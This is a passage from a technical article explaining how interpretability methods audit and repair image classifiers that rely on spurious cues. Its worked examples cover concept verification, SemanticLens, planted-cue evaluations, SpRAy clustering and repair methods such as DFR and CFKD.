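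To prove the rule, a solver searches a region of possible values of x for a counterexample, an x that the classifier labels "truck" although "wings" is at least as strong as "wheels". Both cosine similarities divide by the length of z, so that length cancels out when the solver compares them, leaving a linear inequality. ResNet18's last layer is also linear, so the problem consists only of linear inequalities, and the solver needs at most a few seconds. If it finds no counterexample, the rule holds for every x in the region.

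The region is hard to choose. The team first let each of the 512 numbers range from its lowest to its highest value in photographs that the classifier labels "truck", but this region includes combinations that no photograph produces. For example, suppose x has only two numbers and "wheels" exceeds "wings" by 2x₁ − x₂. Four photographs of trucks give (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The rule holds for all four, but the region also contains (1, 3), where the difference is −1, so the proof fails. The proof succeeds for each of two smaller regions that exclude this point. The smallest difference is 0.5 when both numbers are between 1 and 1.5, and 1 when both are between 2 and 3.

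Mangal and colleagues similarly found that rules held only in small regions for the real network. In the full truck region, the rule that "rectangular" should be stronger than "patterned" came closest to holding, while the solver found large violations of the rule that "wheels" should be stronger than "colored-eyes". Splitting the truck region into 11 parts made the violations smaller. However, two of the parts each contained only a single point, and a proof about a single point shows no more than a test of one photograph.

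A successful proof covers the last layer, the map and every x in the region. It leaves out the convolutional layers that compute x, so it applies to a new photograph only if that photograph's x falls inside the region. The proof also depends on the map to CLIP, which explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test photographs. For one photograph of an aeroplane, CLIP recognised the plane, but ResNet18 and the mapped vector both indicated a ship. The map preserved ResNet18's mistake, which is useful when ResNet18 is the network under test.

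A more serious problem is that most trucks in the photographs used to fit the map have wheels. If ResNet18 used the road to recognise trucks, the best map would still convert its road features into a vector close to CLIP's vector for trucks, which may be close to "wheels". The rule could then hold for a network with no wheel feature. The dataset includes outlines of the wheels, so a tester could cover the wheels and check whether the measured strength of "wheels" falls.

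### Searching and auditing units by text

SemanticLens, developed at Fraunhofer HHI, uses a model such as CLIP to describe the units of another network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each unit, the program collects the images that activate it most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops them to the relevant part. It then converts the crops into vectors and averages them. A tester can type a word such as "watermark" and get the units whose average vectors are closest to the vector for that word.

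For an audit, the tester writes a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. The program measures how closely each unit matches each list and how relevant the unit is to the class. A person has to examine the units that match neither list, so the audit can also find concepts that nobody thought to list.

Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16 classifier that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They took the valid concepts from a dermatologists' checklist covering asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. The spurious concepts included hairs, rulers, plasters and red skin. The classifier had units for valid signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. But units for red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the "other" label, and units for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma" than to "other".

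As one remedy, the team removed 40 of the 512 units in a late layer. As another, they retrained the classifier after dropping images with these artefacts and pasting artefacts onto random training images. Both remedies improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. Only retraining made the classifier much less sensitive to the artefacts. After the team removed the 40 units, a red tint still lowered accuracy on the other conditions by more than 20%.

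The 40 units evidently held only part of the information about the artefacts, much as the three dog channels may have held only part of what the frisbee detector used. The direction of the error is also surprising, because red skin supported the label "other" and a red tint should have helped with those images. The artificial tint may have affected the network differently from naturally red skin.

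An audit of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet found that the network relied partly on carts, palm trees and Indian people to predict the label "ox". The team generated pictures that contained these features but no ox. Pictures with only one of the features almost always got a lower ox score than real photographs of an ox. When all three were present, "ox" was among the five most probable labels in more than half of the pictures. Several weak spurious features can thus add up to a strong one, and a tester who changes only one at a time would miss this. The team audited 26 other ImageNet classes and found that the network relied on some spurious or background feature for each of them.

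### Does the label make the unit fire?

A program that labels a unit from the images that activate it most can pick the wrong shared feature. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests such labels on new images. The method first skips units without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times the median. It then clusters the 20 images that most activate each remaining unit and uses CLIP to suggest labels for each cluster.

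The method tests a label by generating images of it and measuring the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the real images do. An unrelated label should score about 1%. For one unit in a ResNet-18, CLIP suggested the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The first scored 26% and the second 98%, so the method rejected "small round beards".

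On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the final labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. Part of that lead comes from discarding every label below the initial average. If four labels score 90%, 80%, 70% and 20%, their average is 65%. Dropping the 20% label raises the average to 80% without improving any label. Without the verification step, the average was 73%, which is probably the fairer number to compare with 58%.

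A high rate could also have other explanations. Pictures of a curly, dense coat mostly show dogs, so a unit could score well by responding to dogs in general rather than to the coat. Testing it on pictures of short-haired dogs would distinguish the two cases. The image generator must also be able to draw the concept as it would appear in images from the network's cameras. On satellite images, which the generator draws poorly, the average rate fell to 75%.

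The activation rate measures which inputs make the unit fire, but it doesn't measure the unit's effect on the output. Ji and colleagues also tested that effect for one unit in the ResNet-50, labelled for cats' eyes. When they switched it off, accuracy fell mainly for classes of cats. Together, the two results provide the combination of evidence that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* requires, though only for one selected unit. All of these experiments used classifiers. On a detector, the test would also need the object's position, so that the tester could read the unit's activation on the object rather than elsewhere in the picture.

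### Units that respond to several concepts

Many units respond to several unrelated things. One well-known unit responds to cats' heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Such units, called polysemantic, can mislead several of the methods above. Network Dissection gives each unit only its best-matching label, so it might record "cat" and leave out "car". SemanticLens averages the vectors of all the images that activate a unit. If "cat" were (1, 0) and "car" were (0, 1), the average of the two would be (0.5, 0.5), with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to either. A search for "car" might then rank this unit below others that matter less for cars.

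SemanticLens can flag these units with a measure that splits a unit's images into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. The cats and cars would score 1 − 0 = 1, while two clusters of similar cats would score close to 0. The score depends on which images CLIP places close together. A unit that responds to the rounded shape shared by car fronts and cat faces might have a single visual function, even though CLIP places cars and cats far apart.

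Training doesn't necessarily remove such units, because a network can be accurate without specialised units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* cites experiments in which discouraging units from specialising in classes sometimes improved performance. Dreyer and colleagues found more polysemantic units in a narrow ResNet18, where few units have to represent many concepts. Penalising activity during training made units more specialised by reducing how many were active at once.

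Concept embeddings and TCAV look for directions, which are weighted combinations of units, instead of single units. Suppose unit A responds to both cats and cars, and unit B only to cars. Then A − B is high for cats and near zero for cars, even though neither unit alone identifies cats. Embeddings need labelled examples to find such a combination. Sparse autoencoders can suggest combinations without labels, and SemanticLens can then describe them. These autoencoders are small networks that re-express a layer's activations so that only a few values are active at a time.

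Polysemantic units also complicate tests that switch units off. If a tester switches off unit A to see whether a detector uses cats to recognise sofas, the network also loses information about cars. If the sofa score then falls on photographs with a cat, either loss could be the cause. Photographs of sofas without cats would serve as a control, as in the frisbee experiment.

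## How reliable the checks are

A check that finds no spurious feature in a boat detector may have missed one. Researchers therefore test the check on a network with a known fault. They plant a spurious cue in the training data, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and see whether the check finds it. They also run the check on a network without the fault to see how often it raises a false alarm.

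The D-RISE team ran a small test of this kind on a detector by putting coloured dots beside fire hydrants and stop signs. The larger tests have used classifiers.

### Planting a cue and confirming the fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to sort hand X-rays by stage of bone development, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and identify ten breeds of dog. They gave the training images of one class a cue unrelated to the task, either a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. When the cue was a tag, for example, every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class carried the letters "MGH".

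Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. In a test described in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), classifiers learned only four of five planted correlations as shortcuts, so a check would have been right to report nothing for the fifth. The check being tested clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, described the other too loosely (as a continuous sound instead of wind), and raised no false alarms on networks without shortcuts.

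Adebayo and colleagues measured each network's reliance on a cue with a spurious score. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and calculated the share that switched to the cue's class. For example, if a network labels 200 untagged X-rays as something other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its spurious score is 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues counted as normal.

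These thresholds exclude networks that rely only partly on a cue, as the frisbee detector relied on dogs. A check that works on a network with a score of 0.9 may miss a weaker dependence.

A similar score would work for detectors. A tester could put a small sticker beside every boat in the training images, then paste the sticker beside cars that the trained detector labels correctly and count how many it then labels "boat". Pasting the sticker onto empty road would show whether it can produce a detection on its own.

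### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

The team made attribution maps for both kinds of network and compared them using SSIM, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table covers the hand X-rays and two of the four methods: the plain gradient, and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network.

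| Question | Maps compared | Gradient, tag | Guided, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map find a known cue? | faulty network on an image with the cue, and an ideal map of the cue alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Does the map look normal if the cue is unknown? | faulty and normal networks on images without the cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Could a normal network look faulty? | faulty and normal networks on images with the cue | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

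High values are good results on the known-cue question and bad results on the other two. The maps located the tag but not the blur, so they could help a tester who already suspected the tag.

However, the maps often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. With the plain gradient, the normal network's map of a tagged hand had a similarity of 0.56 to a map of the tag alone, not far below the faulty network's 0.65. For dog breeds, the normal network's similarity was higher than the faulty one's (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

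The unknown-cue result is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps wouldn't alert a tester who had only untagged images. But the similarity between the faulty and normal networks' maps was 0.37, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. Maps from two normal networks trained from different random weights might differ just as much, but the paper's tables don't include that comparison.

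TCAV, which estimates how a class score responds to a concept, was less prone to false alarms. When the team tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly.

Another check ranked the training images by their influence on the network's error for one test image. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the network was faulty than if it was sound. A tester would see this difference only if they happened to choose a test image with the cue.

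### The study with 200 people

The team then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues and the other did not. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad (gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of an image), TCAV or the ranking of training images, or they saw only the network's predictions. These were the median answers:

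| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had received the warning rejected the faulty network only with TCAV. Those without a warning didn't conclusively reject it with any method, although every kind of explanation lowered their median rating of it from 4 to 3. With the ranked training images, they also gave the normal network a 3, so those explanations made them more cautious without helping them tell the two networks apart.

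In the wolf experiment, by contrast, nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing explanations. But the snow was easy to see, and the students had also seen a husky in snow labelled "wolf". The two results are compatible if explanations mainly help people who look at images containing the cue and have some reason to suspect it.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity measures are too hard to interpret. They made artificial heatmaps, some ideal and some pure noise. On the unknown-cue measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure couldn't tell them apart.

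Their alternative replaces the human judge with a second classifier. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes in two toy datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 networks of each kind, where guessing gives 0.5.

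| Explanation | Dataset | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | dSprites | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Heatmaps | 3dshapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | dSprites | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Influential training images | 3dshapes | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | dSprites | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Concepts | 3dshapes | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the judge was at least 98% accurate even with heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. A person would notice nothing wrong in these heatmaps, but they evidently contained information about the fault.

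Testers can't yet use this method to find an unknown cue. The judge was trained on 70 networks with the same fault, and anyone who could train those networks would already know what to look for. The judge may also have used a shortcut, such as some general difference between networks trained with and without altered images. Training it on networks that rely on a square and testing it on networks that rely on a stripe would show whether it can recognise an unfamiliar fault.

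### When most alarms are false

A check that does well on planted cues can still raise mostly false alarms on a real network, where spurious features may be rare. Suppose a layer of a boat detector has 100 features, 5 of them spurious, and a check flags 80% of spurious features and 20% of legitimate ones. It flags 4 spurious features and 19 legitimate ones, so only 4 of its 23 flags (17%) are correct.

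Finding the last spurious feature would barely help, raising the share of correct flags from 4 of 23 to 5 of 24. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would help more, because about 4 of 6 flags would then be correct.

A follow-up test can also remove false alarms. If the tester edits images to test each of the 23 flagged features, and this test has the same error rates as the original check, about 3 spurious and 4 legitimate features remain flagged. These numbers hold only if the two tests make independent mistakes. Two kinds of heatmap that both highlight strong edges, for example, would tend to flag the same harmless features.

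### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters heatmaps to search for cues that nobody listed beforehand. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it on their horse classifier. Heatmaps should look alike when the network used the same cue, so an unusual cluster may reveal a shortcut that people miss when they inspect one picture at a time.

The method computes a heatmap for every image, usually with LRP, and often shrinks it. It then links similar heatmaps with a strength of

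s = exp(−d² / 2w²)

Here d is the distance between two heatmaps, and w sets how quickly the link weakens as the distance grows. Suppose w is 0.5 and each heatmap has two numbers, the relevance on the horse and the relevance in the corner of the photograph. The heatmaps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) both highlight the horse. Their squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so their link strength is 0.96. The heatmap (0.1, 0.9) highlights the corner. Its squared distance from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, so the link strength between them is only 0.08.

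SpRAy turns these links into new coordinates for each image. It puts the link strengths in a matrix S and each image's total strength in a diagonal matrix D, then takes the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues. If two groups had no links between them, all images in a group would get the same coordinates. Weak links between the groups blur this separation slightly. A clustering algorithm, or a person looking at a two-dimensional plot, can then separate the groups.

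In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on ResNet-18 classifiers with known cues. They used five two-class tasks, four of them in two versions, which made nine datasets. In the "symmetric" version, the cue matched the class in 98% of 1,000 images, which left two rare groups of 8 training and 2 validation images each. The "asymmetric" version had only one rare group. In the fifth task, classifying ovarian follicles by maturity, size was a natural cue because mature follicles tend to be larger.

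SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of the background. It produced no usable groups when the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender. It failed on four of the nine datasets.

In another task, the classifier had to recognise smiles, and most smiling faces had a more opaque watermark. Only 10 of the 500 unsmiling faces had this watermark. SpRAy flagged 30 unsmiling faces as having it, and 6 of them did. It wrongly flagged only about 5% of the other 490 unsmiling faces, but 80% of its flags were wrong. As in the boat example, most flags can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low, if the thing being sought is rare.

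Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on plots made with many different settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, but an auditor who didn't might have no reason to prefer one plot over another.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a cue other than the intended one. On tissue images, where the intended cue was the colour cast of each hospital's images, it separated those with a black bar across part of the picture, which happened to appear in only one class. On the hair images, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures to find the intended cue, but either could be a real shortcut that nobody had planned. Pasting the bar onto other images and computing a spurious score would help settle whether the bar is one.

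### An audit of chest X-ray features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, audited a classifier that detects collapsed lungs. The classifier was a linear layer on top of RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on X-rays. In their training set, all 576 X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition, and none of the 576 X-rays without a collapsed lung did, so the drain alone was enough to predict the label.

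A sparse autoencoder produced 12,288 features, and the 120 that best separated the two classes were kept. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 scored each of these from 0 to 10 based on the five X-rays that most activated the feature, with the active areas highlighted.

The team tried two prompts. The first named chest drains as the suspected shortcut and asked whether each feature marked a tube or drain, which led to 24 flagged features. The second asked for any cue that wasn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung, and led to 38. The two lists shared 18 features, so the second prompt found three quarters of the features flagged with the first. It also flagged ECG leads, text printed on the X-rays and image borders.

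The general prompt didn't mention drains, but it listed medical devices, borders and text as examples of spurious cues, so the language model had more help than an auditor would have with a completely unknown cue. The scores also describe what a feature highlights, not how much the classifier uses it. The 20 features flagged only with the general prompt could be further shortcuts or false alarms.

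### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

Removing a suspected cue can show whether the network depended on it. If water misleads a boat detector, the detector should find more boats on land once it can no longer use water. Let h be 1 if an image shows a hull and w be 1 if it shows water, and let the network's boat score be σ(2h + 4w − 3). Setting a feature to its average value of 0.5 in every image removes its influence.

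| Image | Original score | Water set to 0.5 | Hull set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat on water | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| boat on a trailer | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| car on a dry road | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| car on a flooded road | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the original network gets the trailer and the flooded road wrong. Removing water corrects both errors but makes the network less confident about ordinary boats. Removing the hull makes both errors worse.

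Fel and colleagues ran a test like this on the X-ray classifier. They used the flagged features to rank X-rays by how strongly each image showed the suspected cues. They then took the difference between the average activations of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images as a direction, and retrained the final layer with a penalty for letting that direction affect the diagnosis. Penalising eight directions together worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the flagged features included several cues.

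Before the repair, the classifier's accuracy was 33.3% on the worst of four groups (X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, each with and without a drain). The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, and several repaired versions matched or exceeded that. This supports the diagnosis that the flagged cues had misled the classifier. But the test set had only 25 patients per group, so an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The team also needed drain labels to choose the repair's settings, so the procedure wasn't fully automatic.

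A failed repair is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the repair method may be inadequate. For example, retraining YOLO26M on changed backgrounds brought little improvement on new ones, but backgrounds may still have been important to its detections.

Delzer and Bender applied five repair methods to the same faulty networks, and the results depended on the method. Four of the methods need to know which images contain the cue, and they supplied correct labels for these. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and cue. The "nine datasets" column averages the published results.

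| Method | How it works | Nine datasets | Brightness, symmetric | Colour cast, symmetric | Colour cast, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 64.7 | 51.1 | 55.3 | 75.4 |
| DFR | retrains the last layer on equally large groups | 68.8 | 52.1 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| Group DRO | retrains all layers, giving more weight to groups with large errors | 71.3 | 61.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| P-ClArC | sets the cue's direction to its average in images without the cue | 75.2 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 81.5 |
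| RR-ClArC | retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to the cue's direction | 78.9 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 75.1 |
| CFKD | adds altered images that fooled the network | 84.1 | 94.5 | 78.7 | 75.4 |

CFKD, which Bender helped develop, did best on six of the nine datasets. It alters an image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with the original label. In these experiments the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked.

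DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, only eight per group in most datasets, whereas its developers recommend retraining on images the network hasn't seen. The network often already classified all the reused images correctly, so it had little left to learn from them.

A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. Colour was a known cue in the asymmetric colour-cast dataset, and three repair methods raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but RR-ClArC and CFKD brought no improvement. A tester who tried only CFKD could have concluded that colour didn't matter.

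### Choosing a repair from two images

The ranking of the repair methods is also uncertain, because most of the datasets had only two validation images in each rare group. Delzer and Bender used the validation images to choose settings such as the layer to repair and the strength of the penalty. With two images, accuracy on a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A search might produce 50 poor repairs, each of which recognises 30% of boats on land, and one good repair that recognises 90%. Each poor repair has a 9% chance (0.3²) of getting both validation images right, so if the repairs make independent errors, about four or five poor ones would do so. The good repair has a 19% chance of missing at least one image, and even if it gets both right, it only ties with those poor repairs. With 100 validation images of boats on land, the poor repairs would score about 30%, give or take 9 points, well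 below the good repair's score of about 90%.

The study shows signs of this problem. On the brightness dataset, RR-ClArC reached 79.6% with the correct cue labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. On the smiling faces, the version of RR-ClArC the team chose using SpRAy's labels reached 57.0%, but the version that ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well as the best version with correct labels.

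Chance affects results more when a method has many settings. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to search, which probably made their results more stable. Delzer and Bender also trained only one faulty network per dataset, so a difference of a few points between two methods may not recur with another network.

A developer who wants to repair a boat detector could photograph 200 boats on land, use half of the pictures to choose among possible repairs, and test the chosen repair on the other half. The test needs separate pictures because when many repairs are compared, the best score is usually partly due to luck.
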